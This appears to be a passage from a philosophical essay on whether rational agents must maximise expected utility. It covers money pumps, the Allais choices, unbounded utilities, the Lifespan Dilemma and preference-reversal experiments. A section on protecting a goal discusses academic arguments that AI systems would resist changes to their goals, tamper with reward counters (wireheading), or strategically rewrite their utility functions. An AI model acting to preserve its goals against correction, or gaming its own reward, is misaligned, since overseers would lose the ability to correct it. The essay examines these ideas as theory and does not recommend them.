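The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of the coherence argument. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), he works through examples in which people who violate expected utility theory waste money or give up things they want. He then points to a large family of theorems that start from different assumptions and all lead to probabilities and utilities, which he compares to "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". He thinks no rival to expected utility has comparable support. On this view, an agent whose behaviour can't be described as fitting this structure must be working against its own goals somewhere.

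Thornley checked the theorems that people cite and found none that establishes the first premise. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey aren't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that certain agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only degrees of belief, as does Cox's theorem.

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that rationality requires a utility function. Under the theorem, a policy for choosing actions based on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent with incomplete preferences will suffer a loss.

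Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, which claimed to derive expected utility solely from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* recounts Omohundro's best-known example, a traveller who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland, and so spends a fortune on taxis. The example is an argument against cyclic preferences, but an agent can avoid those and still leave many options unranked.

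A commenter on Thornley's post answered with a small theorem. Suppose that an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and that a dealer can never make money by taking it on a round trip. If the agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2 and from 2 to 3, it must demand payment to go from 3 back to 1, since otherwise the round trip would be a money pump. Thornley accepted the theorem but said it rules out only cycles. The theorem also assumes completeness, because it gives the agent exactly one price for every move, and the owner of the egg has no such single price.

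The commenter also thought Thornley was reading people too literally. An English summary of a theorem always leaves out some conditions, and critics had already questioned whether an agent must have preferences about everything. By the end, Thornley and the commenter agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether anyone had made a serious error.

Thornley is right that the first premise isn't a theorem. But if we add completeness and transitivity, the complete class theorem connects avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility, so the question is whether to accept those assumptions. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson claims to have compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, though not for continuity. Thornley's policy is a good reply to the pump for completeness. It also weakens the others, because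 Gustafsson assumes complete preferences in his pumps for the remaining axioms.

### The Allais choices

Independence faces a different challenge, because many people violate it in the Allais choices. We can see how by setting out the payoffs in Weber's *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, one of which will win.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
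|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

People typically choose A over B and D over C. Let $0 have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of m and $5 million a utility of f. Choosing A means that m > 0.89m + 0.10f, so 0.11m > 0.10f. Choosing D means that 0.10f > 0.11m. No values of m and f satisfy both.

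Savage made these choices himself when Allais first presented him with the problem, then decided that he had made an error. If one of tickets 12 to 100 wins, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D, so those tickets shouldn't affect either choice. On the first 11 tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Allais thought it could be reasonable to pay extra for certainty, which only A offers. Buchak's risk-weighted theory also permits these choices.

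We can try to money-pump someone who makes these choices. She holds C and pays a cent to swap it for D. The organisers then announce whether the winning ticket is among the first 11. If it is, she has a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, and she can pay another cent to swap this for a certain $1 million. If she still prefers certainty, she makes the swap, and has paid two cents for the million she would have had by keeping C. If the ticket is not among the first 11, she has wasted a cent.

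She can avoid this loss by foreseeing the second swap and refusing the first. She may also keep D because she thinks the risk she ran before the announcement still matters, just as the parent with one treat thinks a fair toss still matters after the coin has landed. So this pump works only if she ignores both the coming swap and the risk she has already run. A stronger pump would need further assumptions about how she ought to treat future choices and past risks.

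### Obeying the axioms without maximising utility

Even if every money pump argument succeeded, it wouldn't follow that people ought to maximise expected utility in the sense relevant to the identification claim. Meacham and Weisberg used the case of Holmes and Moriarty to show that the function representing someone's preferences may not describe their mind. They argue that this possible mismatch also undermines using representation theorems to justify expected utility as a rule.

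Suppose a blow to the head changes the strength of Ruth's desires to 1 for Thai food, 0.2 for pizza and 0 for toast, but leaves her preferences as they were. She still chooses pizza when the chance of a table is 50 per cent. Measured by her real desires, pizza is worth 0.2 and the walk 0.5, so she isn't maximising expected utility. But her preferences still satisfy every axiom and no dealer can exploit her, so the coherence argument doesn't show that she is irrational.

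To close the gap, we need to assume that the function in the theorem matches her real beliefs and desires. If this is an empirical claim, Meacham and Weisberg think the evidence is against it. People who know that cockroaches are harmless will leave a room to avoid one, and people give in to temptations that they know are bad for them. If the claim is true by definition, "utility" no longer refers to the desires we were interested in. Meacham and Weisberg would rather defend the rule as we defend claims in ethics, by weighing its advantages and checking it against our judgements about cases.

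In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran starts from probabilities and utilities and tries to justify maximising expected utility in another way. A familiar argument is that the rule almost certainly leads to a good total over a long series of gambles. Easwaran objects that a good series may contain bad individual choices, and that a gambler could still be unlucky in any finite series. Explaining why a high chance of a good total outweighs a small chance of disaster would require weighing probabilities against utilities, which is what the argument was supposed to justify.

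Easwaran's own theory starts with a restricted dominance principle and adds rules about when an agent should be indifferent. For instance, suppose that moving a unit of utility from one state to an equally likely one makes an act neither better nor worse. Then a coin toss that gives 10 units on heads and 0 on tails is as good as getting 5 units either way, so it is better than getting 4 either way. Easwaran shows that natural assumptions of this kind yield every preference that expected utility theory requires, and that these preferences are consistent.

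Someone who cares about security can reject the rule about moving units, and Easwaran designed the theory so that people can replace such assumptions without starting again. This makes clear which assumption is in dispute. But the theory tells agents who already have utilities how to use them, and doesn't show that a rational agent must have them. It also leaves some acts unranked, perhaps because an agent can't compare a life in the army with a life in the priesthood.

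### What the preferences would have to be

Wedgwood argues that the usual defence of expected utility fails even before we reach this gap. Followers of Hume think that a rational agent's choices should serve its preferences, whatever they are. Wedgwood considers three ordinary mental states as candidates for these preferences.

Liking some things more than others isn't enough to define a utility function, because likings respond to particular features and often conflict. Someone may enjoy a man's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous. Such mixed feelings are not irrational, but they don't produce a single ranking.

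If preferences are choices, they can depend on what else is available. Suppose someone thinks that careers in the army and the church are too different to rank. Offered only these two, she finds both acceptable. If she is also offered an army career that pays $500 more, the original army career is no longer acceptable, because the new one is plainly better, but the church still is. She therefore chooses the church over the original army career only when the third option is available. No fixed utilities can represent both patterns of choice. Splitting the army career into two outcomes, as Maurice split staying at home, would bring back the problem of impossible lotteries.

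Preferences could also be judgements about which option is better, but an agent should sometimes choose the option it thinks is probably worse. Suppose it is 51 per cent confident that A is better than B by 1 unit and 49 per cent confident that B is better than A by 100. It should choose B, because on average B is better by 0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 1 = 48.49 units. We could instead define preferring B as expecting more goodness from it, and such preferences would satisfy the coherence axioms. But the agent's beliefs about goodness would then fully explain its preferences, leaving nothing for utility to explain. Wedgwood concludes that rational choices maximise expected goodness of some kind.

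This is a serious problem for anyone who wants preferences to be both familiar mental states and the foundation of the theory. It is less serious for someone who, like Guala, treats preferences as dispositions to choose. Wedgwood sets dispositions aside because he thinks rationality places weaker demands on them than on actual attitudes, but a defender of Guala could dispute that. The two-careers case also depends on the agent having a preferential gap. If an agent ranks everything, its choices need not shift in this way.

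### When people see their own violations

If the axioms are requirements of rationality, we might expect people to accept them on reflection, as Savage did. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this by giving 29 people hypothetical versions of the Allais choices. Those who violated independence then read an argument for obeying it, and those who obeyed it read Allais's argument for violating it. When everyone chose again, violating independence was still the most common pattern.

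*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites a recent repeat of this experiment with 147 people and real money. About 41 per cent violated independence before reading the arguments, and about the same share did so afterwards. Many people changed their minds, but in both directions. Of the 60 who had violated independence, 32 switched to obeying it, and 31 of the 87 who had obeyed it switched to the choices Allais defended.

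In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) got a result more favourable to Savage by asking people about the axioms first. They showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, general rules for choosing between lotteries, illustrated with coloured circles. Each person decided whether to let a rule choose for them or to choose for themselves, and these decisions could affect their pay. Six of the rules were standard axioms, including transitivity and independence, and six were their opposites. People then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked to produce violations. Finally, participants saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had adopted, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

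About 85 per cent of people adopted a typical axiom, compared with about 10 per cent for its opposite. But adopting an axiom didn't make people more likely to obey it. Of those who adopted independence, 75 per cent violated it at least once. The table shows what people did about their violations. Its total covers all six axioms, and a few responses fell into none of its three categories.

| Axiom | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
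|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of the axioms are mistakes by people's own standards. This is convincing for transitivity but not for independence. In their online experiment with 500 people, those who had adopted independence changed their choices to fit it in 31 per cent of conflicts. Those who had adopted its opposite, a rule with nothing to recommend it, changed their choices to fit that rule in 31 per cent too. Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. They found that people were significantly more likely to change their choices to fit an axiom than to fit its opposite for only two axioms, transitivity and the rule that removing an unchosen option shouldn't change the choice. They suggest that violations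 of independence may be harder to recognise because the axiom involves mixtures of lotteries.

Neither kind of experiment tests completeness. Nielsen and Rehbeck count a lottery as preferred if someone chooses it, and acknowledge that they can't detect indifference. They couldn't detect a preferential gap either, so they have no evidence on completeness, the axiom that the coherence argument has most trouble with.

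If someone accepts an axiom, sees that they have broken it and wants to change their choice, we have good reason to call the choice a mistake and to help them avoid it. But if someone understands Savage's argument and still prefers A and D, we can't conclude that they are irrational, however many others side with Savage. Accepting the independence axiom also doesn't tell people which choice to change. Someone who has chosen A and D could satisfy it by switching to either A and C or B and D. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $5 million a utility of 1, the first correction puts the utility of $1 million at 10/11 or more, and the second puts it at 10/11 or less.

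## Whether an agent may revise its utility function

Someone who finds a conflict among their preferences has to give something up, and the axioms don't determine what. Yudkowsky thinks the utility function should stay fixed. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), he wrote that "the utility function is not up for grabs", which became a popular saying among people who apply decision theory to AI. He was replying to the philosopher Vann McGee, who had argued that we need *bounded* utility functions, which never rise above some ceiling. Without a bound, McGee warned, an infinite series of bets could guarantee us a loss. Yudkowsky answered that he loves life without limit, and that he should change his way of making decisions if it can't cope with that.

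According to *The Utility Function Is Not Up For Grabs*, a wiki entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, decision theory is meant to help people win but doesn't determine what counts as winning.

### The Lifespan Dilemma

Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009), which develops an argument by Wei Dai, describes a case in which an unbounded utility function seems to lead to a terrible outcome. Suppose Ruth has an 80 per cent chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and will otherwise die within the hour. Omega, an imaginary being that always keeps its word, offers to lengthen this life to 10^(10^(10^10)) years for a penny, but the trade would also multiply her chance of survival by 0.999999, lowering it to 79.99992 per cent. Even if Ruth cared only about the logarithm of her lifespan, that number would rise from 10^10 to 10^(10^10), so the trade looks well worth taking.

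Omega then keeps offering her the same kind of trade, now for free. After about 2.3 billion trades, Ruth's chance of survival is 1 in 10^1000. If she survives, the number of years she will live is a tower of about 2.3 billion tens, each the exponent of the ten below it, but she will almost certainly die within the hour. When Omega offers to restore her original gamble for another penny, she gladly pays.

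Ruth preferred each new gamble to the one before it, but she prefers the original gamble to the last. Her preferences form a cycle, and Omega has used it to take two cents from her. LessWrong's *Lifespan Dilemma* lists two ways to reject the last gamble: stop maximising expected utility, or have a bounded utility function.

A bound helps because it limits how far Ruth's chance of survival can fall. Suppose dying within the hour has a utility of 0, the original long life has a utility of 0.9, and no life, however long, has a utility above 1. The original gamble then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Ruth makes only trades that raise her expected utility, which therefore never falls below 0.72. Because no life has a utility above 1, her expected utility can't exceed her chance of survival, so that chance can't fall below 72 per cent.

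If Ruth's utility function is unbounded, Omega can always find a life long enough to make up for a lower chance of getting it. The lives in the story may not be long enough for every unbounded function, though. If Ruth's utility were the number of tens in the tower, each trade would add only one. She would stop at about a million tens, with a 29 per cent chance of survival. To keep her trading, Omega would have to offer lives that grew even faster.

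In the comments, a reader called pengvado used the saying to argue against switching to a bounded function. If someone cares about life without bound, then a bounded function would have them pursue something other than what they want. We can set out the argument like this:

1. My utility function describes what I value.
2. Decision theory is only about how to act on what I value.
3. So if decision theory leads to a conclusion I dislike, that is no reason to change my utility function.

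A bounded function can also lead to a choice that seems absurd. If Ruth has an 80 per cent chance of a life whose utility is very close to the upper bound, she won't pay a penny to exchange it for the same chance of a vastly longer life.

### Which function Ruth had to begin with

The main objection to this argument is that von Neumann and Morgenstern derive utility from preferences between gambles, and the last gamble in the story is one of those. Suppose that, on reflection, Ruth prefers her original gamble to a 1 in 10^1000 chance of any life, however long. Give the original long life a utility of 1. Then for every life X,

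0.8 > 10^(−1000) × u(X), so u(X) < 8 × 10^999.

That number is enormous, but it is a bound. If this is what Ruth prefers, her utility function was never unbounded, and she isn't changing it when she says it has a ceiling.

However, Ruth also wanted to make every trade. While she has both preferences, she has no utility function, because no assignment of numbers can represent cyclic preferences. She could resolve the conflict by turning down one of the trades or by accepting the last gamble. For a constructivist, her utility function depends on which she does, so there is no earlier function that the saying could apply to. The argument works only for a realist, who thinks there is already a fact about how much Ruth values long lives, whichever gambles she would accept.

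LessWrong's entry makes the same assumption. It allows that rationality can constrain what you want if what you thought you wanted was inconsistent or failed to reflect "what you actually wanted". An earlier version mentioned only wants that were logically contradictory. The revised version implies that people have real wants and can be mistaken about them.

Another commenter on *The Lifespan Dilemma* asked how the saying fits with Yudkowsky's belief that moral arguments can and should persuade us. One reply was that we can learn about things that never change. The set of prime numbers didn't grow when someone proved it was infinite, and Ruth might similarly learn something about her utility function from an argument without altering the function. The commenter accepted that the saying might mean this, but doubted that everyone has such a function to discover. That doubt seems justified,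 because the representation theorem provides a function only for people whose preferences already satisfy the axioms.

Yudkowsky's example shows how hard it is to work out one's utility function by introspection. He wrote that there is no number N for which he would prefer an 80.0001 per cent chance of living N years to an 80 per cent chance of living forever plus a 0.0001 per cent chance of living a googolplex (10^(10^100)) years. A bounded utility function can produce this preference, although he thought it showed that his was unbounded. Suppose the utility of a finite life rises towards 1 as the life gets longer, and living forever has a utility of 2. The chance of N years then has an expected utility of at most 0.800001, while the other gamble has an expected utility of more than 1.6.

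If he satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, his preference for living forever over any finite life in fact implies that the utility of finite lives is bounded above. The axioms imply that every outcome has a finite utility, including living forever, and every finite life must have a lower utility than that. To avoid this bound, he would have to reject the continuity axiom and treat living forever as infinitely good.

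Someone with a bounded utility function can still love life without limit in one sense, because they can always prefer a longer life to a shorter one. The bound affects only how much they would risk for the extra years.

### Whether refusing the last gamble is a mistake

A realist can reply that Ruth does value long lives without bound and that her refusal is the mistake. People are bad at feeling the difference between very large numbers. One commenter said that making an already immense lifespan vastly longer meant about as little to them as adding one dollar to a billion. If Ruth refuses the last gamble because all these lives just seem very long to her, her refusal is weak evidence of how much she values them.

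But the same weakness could explain why she accepted the trades. She can't feel the difference between an 80 per cent chance of survival and a 79.99992 per cent chance, so she may have treated a real loss as nothing 2.3 billion times. Some people also refuse such gambles when the numbers are small. One commenter would rather have one ordinary lifespan for certain than an even chance of ten lifespans or immediate death, and wouldn't choose to become someone who preferred the gamble. This implies only that the commenter values ten lifespans less than twice as much as one, not that there is a ceiling on how much a longer life can be worth. But it suggests that people can refuse to risk a good life for a longer one without being confused about large numbers.

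To show that the refusal is a mistake, a realist needs evidence, apart from her gambles, of how much Ruth values these lives. The French students could judge directly whether two gains in money felt equally large, but nobody has a reliable feeling about the gap between a life of 10^(10^10) years and a longer one. Yudkowsky thinks people go wrong in some similar puzzles because they fail to multiply, but he admitted this dilemma confused him.

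Another commenter suggested keeping an unbounded function and changing the rule for evaluating gambles. Buchak's risk weights aren't enough to solve the problem. If Ruth weights the better outcome by the square of its probability, the original gamble is worth 0.8² = 0.64 when the original long life has a utility of 1. A 1 in 10^1000 chance has a weight of 10^(−2000), so she would still prefer that chance if it offered a life with a utility above 6.4 × 10^1999. To avoid this, she would have to give sufficiently small chances no weight.

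Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas prove a more general result in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, without assuming that anyone has a utility function. They show that any way of ranking such gambles must have one of three unpleasant features: it is reckless, timid, or intransitive. A *reckless* agent would give up any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. A *timid* agent would sometimes pass up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Ruth is reckless if she accepts the last gamble, timid if she refuses one of the trades, and intransitive if she chooses as she did in the story.

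Philosophers also call recklessness *fanaticism*. In *On two arguments for fanaticism*, Russell finds that the general principles behind two arguments for fanaticism are inconsistent with it, although narrower versions of those principles support it. Russell thinks all the consistent views are very strange.

### Gambles with infinitely many outcomes

Unbounded utilities cause worse trouble when a gamble can have infinitely many outcomes. Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) starts from an endless list of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. Suppose their utilities are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and dying within the hour has a utility of 0. A gamble gives death with probability 1/2, the first good outcome with probability 1/4, the next with 1/8, and so on. We can describe this gamble in two ways.

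| Probability | Listed one outcome at a time | Grouped into coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 or 1, worth 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0 or 3, worth 1.5 |
| 1/8 | 3 | 0 or 9, worth 4.5 |
| 1/16 | 9 | 0 or 27, worth 13.5 |
| … | … | … |

Every row is better in the last column. But both columns give the same overall chances. The tosses give death with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, the first good outcome with probability 1/4, and so on. If improving every part of a gamble improves the whole, this gamble is better than itself. The proof doesn't require the agent's preferences to be complete or transitive.

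Christiano also considers agents for whom outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. For these agents, there is a gamble that we can divide into parts that are all worse than some fixed outcome, or regroup into parts that are all better than it.

The easiest solution is to give up unbounded utilities, but Christiano doubts that we can "reject" them, since they are part of what someone prefers. The alternatives also have serious problems. If we treat all infinitely good gambles as incomparable or equally good, adding a dollar to every possible outcome may make no difference. If we ignore probabilities below some threshold, combining several gambles can push a chance below it and reverse a preference. Christiano suggests that someone committed to unbounded utilities might do best to stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty.

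Some commenters would instead exclude gambles like this one, either by forbidding infinite combinations or by requiring that extremely good outcomes be extremely unlikely. The choice of axioms also matters, since Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for finite gambles permits unbounded utilities but Savage's axioms rule them out. The LessWrong post *Utility need not be bounded* offers revised axioms that agree with Savage's wherever his apply and also allow unbounded utility.

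Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show how such preferences could cost someone money. Lin values every extra dollar equally, however rich she is. She owns a ticket for the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The ticket pays $2 if heads comes up on the first toss, $4 if it takes two tosses, $8 if it takes three, and so on. The first n possible prizes alone give it an expected value of

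1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + … + 1/2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = n dollars,

so the ticket is worth more to Lin than any finite sum. Yet it is certain to pay a finite sum. If Lin had something that was worth more to her than every finite sum, she wouldn't exchange it for the ticket. No outcome could be worth exactly as much as the ticket.

A stranger offers Lin $100 to swap her ticket for one in a separate game with the same rules. She spends $50 on a taxi to meet him. When she arrives, she learns that his ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than $116, so she refuses the swap and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever his ticket had won, because it could only have won a finite sum.

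Lin might foresee this and stay at home. But Russell and Isaacs describe another version in which she would learn the result of *her* ticket and then have the chance to pay $100 to swap it for his. She knows she would swap no matter what her ticket had won. Before hearing the result, she thinks swapping on those terms is worse than losing $50, so she pays $50 to avoid hearing it. She would have done better to hear the result and keep her ticket.

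Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which says that if one option is better than another under every possibility on a list, it should be better overall, even if the list is infinite. They argue that the usual reasons for accepting Savage's principle about finite lists apply equally to infinite ones. Someone who rejects Savage's principle, as Buchak does, can also reject theirs. Russell and Isaacs object only to preferences under which some gambles don't match any possible outcome in value, not to infinite utilities.

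These results weaken the second premise of pengvado's argument. Principles for choosing between gambles can restrict what an agent values, at least if its values include how much it would risk for the things it cares about. Lin presumably also wants to avoid wasting $50 on taxis, and the saying gives her no reason to protect her attitude to money instead of that preference.

### Protecting a goal

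An agent might also be able to directly change what it wants, by taking a drug or rewriting its own code. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses, because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee that he would kill some of them if he took it. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), Omohundro argued that AI systems would usually protect their goals for similar reasons.

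*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that cares only about paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. Suppose it will make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps its goal, or 5,000 thumbtacks and 10 paperclips if it switches. After switching, it would give the second future a utility of 5,000. But it has to decide with its current utility function, which assigns the two futures utilities of 1,000 and 10.

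If an agent judged each future by the utility function it would have in that future, it would choose whatever goal was easiest to satisfy. AI researchers worry about a similar problem called wireheading, in which an AI tampers with the internal counter that measures its success. Miller and colleagues think that such an AI wanted a high number on the counter all along, so its goal hasn't changed and we were wrong about what it was.

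Some people go further and say that if you want to change your utility function, it was never really yours. This is plausible if you want the change for its own sake, since a full description of your preferences would already include that wish. But you can also want the change because of its effects.

Miller and colleagues describe an AI that promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Suppose her being nice adds 10 to the AI's utility and giving the reward subtracts 3. Once she has been nice, the AI gets 10 if it breaks its promise and 7 if it keeps it. Alice expects it to break the promise, so she is mean, and the AI gets 0. But if the AI lets her see that it has changed its utility function to subtract 5 for breaking a promise, it would get only 5 by breaking this one. Alice can then trust it, so she is nice and gets her reward. The AI ends up with 7 by its original utility function,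 rather than 0.

Alice is responding to the AI's utility function, and with the old one the AI would have had no reason to pay her. It therefore could not have achieved the same result by keeping that function and acting as it would under the new one. Changing the function helps only if the AI cares how others treat it and they can see at least part of its function. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, two agents must agree how to divide $100 or get nothing. An agent that changes its function so that it would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, unless the other agent has made the same change.

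An agent with an unbounded utility function might benefit from adopting a bounded one. Miller and colleagues discuss *Pascal's mugging*, in which someone demands resources by threatening an astronomical harm that they almost certainly can't cause. An AI could discourage such threats by visibly ceasing to care about very unlikely disasters. This is consistent with the saying, because the AI makes the change to get more of what it already values.

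People can also benefit from changing their goals when nobody is watching. Someone who wants to be a diplomat but finds foreign policy papers boring would be better off becoming interested in them for their own sake, since people work harder at things they enjoy.

Changing a utility function is risky because the new function will control any later changes. Miller and colleagues imagine that a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. The allies then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. Suppose war would leave them with 40 of each product, while surrender would produce 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Because they now value an outcome by the average of the two amounts, war is worth 40 and surrender 150, so they surrender. The paperclip maker, which originally cared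 only about paperclips, now wants to get rid of them, although it approved of both changes when it made them.

The paperclip maker could have prevented this by adding a rule against any later change that would be worse by its original utility function. But Miller and colleagues point out that its allies would trust it less if its old goals could easily undo its new ones.

### Wanting and valuing

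People usually want to change their desires for reasons other than influencing someone else. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes an addict who hates being addicted. The addict wants the drug but also wants to stay clean, and wants to act on the second desire. Frankfurt calls wanting a particular desire to lead to action a *second-order volition*. The addict identifies with the desire to stay clean and sees the craving as alien.

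If we worked out this addict's utility function from daily choices alone, taking the drug would have the highest utility. By the reasoning about Gandhi's pill, the addict should then refuse a cure, since it would mean fewer doses. But the addict would love a cure. We can account for this by describing the outcomes more fully. Let living without the craving have a utility of 1, taking the drug while craving it 0.6, and craving it but going without 0. An agent with these utilities takes the drug every day and accepts a cure as soon as someone offers it.

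Accepting the cure doesn't change this function, so the addict doesn't need to disown it. But the function doesn't represent whether the addict feels that the craving is alien, which is what interested Frankfurt. Someone who enjoys the drug and would give it up only to save money could have the same three utilities without that feeling.

Gary Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that a second-order desire is just another desire, and that Frankfurt hadn't explained why it should have any special authority. Watson instead distinguished what people want from what they value. In one of his examples, a squash player who has just lost badly wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, even though he sees nothing good at all in doing so.

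This distinction is a problem for the first premise of pengvado's argument. A utility function based on people's choices combines their values with the urges that affect their behaviour. A function based only on their values would leave out the urges, but people would sometimes fail to maximise it, so we couldn't reliably work it out from their choices. The saying is more plausible if it is about values, since people often have good reason to get rid of urges that conflict with what they value. But people's values also change, sometimes deliberately.

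### Coming to value something new

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices, such as whether to have a child, that can change what someone cares about in ways they can't foresee. Suppose a woman gives a childless life a utility of 10 and parenthood a utility of 6, but having a child would lead her to give parenthood 10 and a childless life 4. If she decides using her present utility function, as Gandhi did, she will stay childless. If she becomes a parent anyway, the same reasoning will lead her to refuse a pill that would restore her old preferences. In each case she keeps the preferences she already has, but this reasoning gives her no grounds to think they are better.

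Gandhi's refusal is convincing partly because wanting to kill people is a terrible desire to acquire. The prospective parent may see nothing wrong with the values she would gain. But Paul argues that she can't know what being a parent would be like for her until she is one, so she has no good basis for the figure of 6. Gandhi doesn't have this difficulty. Paul suggests that the prospective parent can still choose rationally by asking whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become.

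Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who set out to acquire a value. For example, a student takes a class because she wants to learn to love classical music. She still finds it dull and may need to promise herself a treat for staying awake. She has some sense that the music is worth loving, but knows she doesn't yet appreciate it properly. Callard calls reasons like hers *proleptic*, because they anticipate a value she doesn't yet fully grasp.

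We could try to describe the student as having a fixed utility function that she doesn't fully know. Suppose taking the class would lower her utility by 2 units, and she thinks loving music is equally likely to raise it by 10 or not at all. On average she would gain 5 − 2 = 3, so she should take the class. If she comes to love music, she has only discovered what satisfies the function she already had.

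That works if there was already a fact about how much music was worth to her. But on Callard's account, the student partly makes herself into someone who values music, through months of listening and study. Before the class, perhaps there was no fact about whether music was worth 10 or nothing to her, and so no answer for her to discover.

The student could reasonably refuse a pill that made her love music without understanding it, so a present desire to love music doesn't fully explain why she takes the class. She also hopes to appreciate what is good about the music, and she can't yet say what that is. Omohundro's argument applies to agents that can judge any change in their goals by a utility function they already have. The student can't do this, even if all her present preferences satisfy the axioms.

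## Whether people have utility functions

Ruth ranks two dinners the same way whether she chooses between them or says how much each is worth to her. Many real people don't, and the best-known evidence comes from experiments that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first published in 1971.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic showed people pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. *Evaluation Scale or Output Format* gives an example:

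- the P-bet: a 28 in 36 chance of winning $10, worth $7.78 on average
- the $-bet: a 3 in 36 chance of winning $100, worth $8.33 on average

Most people choose the P-bet, but when they name a selling price for each bet, most ask more for the $-bet. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students put a higher price on the $-bet in every pair where they had chosen the P-bet.

Suppose someone chooses the P-bet over the $-bet but values the P-bet at $7 and the $-bet at $12. If she prefers more money to less, her prices imply that she prefers the $-bet, so no utility function for money can produce both her choice and her prices. Buchak's risk weights don't help, because they also give each bet a single place in the ranking. A dealer could sell her the $-bet for $12, let her swap it for the P-bet, and buy that back for $7. She would then have no bet and $5 less than she started with.

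The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect came from the psychologists' methods, and in 1979 they published an experiment designed to remove it. When nothing was at stake, 56 per cent of choices of the P-bet conflicted with the prices people gave. When people played for real money, 70 per cent did. Choices of the $-bet conflicted with prices only 11 to 13 per cent of the time, though carelessness should produce both kinds of reversal about equally often.

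Collins and James (2015) report that preference reversal survived all of Grether and Plott's variations, although Cox and Grether made it less common in 1996. Letting people compare the bets more easily while they set prices doesn't reduce it, according to *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*. It also occurs with payments made at different times. In an experiment in *Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making*, people chose a smaller, earlier payment over a larger, later one 74 per cent of the time, but bid more for the earlier payment only 31 per cent of the time.

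Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, looked for the source of the inconsistency by adding a sure sum of money to the options. Suppose the woman in the example can have $9 for certain. She prices the $-bet above $9 and the P-bet below it. If she also *chooses* the $-bet over $9, and $9 over the P-bet, then her choices form a cycle, because she chose the P-bet over the $-bet. But if she chooses $9 over the $-bet, her choices are consistent and she has overpriced that bet. About a tenth of the reversals came from cycles, and about two thirds came from overpricing the $-bet alone. Tversky and colleagues argue that because a price is a sum of money, people focus more on the size of the prize when they set a price than when they choose. *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* links reversals to such shifts of attention.

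So many of these people may have had an orderly ranking of the bets and a poor method of turning it into prices.

### How nearly choices fit a function

In 2014 Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman published a much larger study that looked only at choices. They asked 1,182 adults from a Dutch survey panel to make 25 decisions each. In each decision, people divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that both were equally likely to be chosen. The cost of putting a dollar in each account varied between decisions.

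To see how the researchers scored consistency, suppose someone has 100 tokens to spend. A dollar in the first account costs 1 token and a dollar in the second costs 2, and she buys $20 in the first and $40 in the second. Later the prices are swapped, and she buys $40 in the first and $20 in the second. Each time she spent 100 tokens when she could have had her other purchase for 80. She therefore seems to prefer each purchase to the other, which is inconsistent. The inconsistency disappears if we shrink both budgets to 80 per cent, so she scores 0.8. Someone whose choices are all consistent scores 1.

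The average score was 0.881, which means the researchers had to shrink the typical person's budgets by about 12 per cent. Richer, younger and better-educated people were more consistent. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth.

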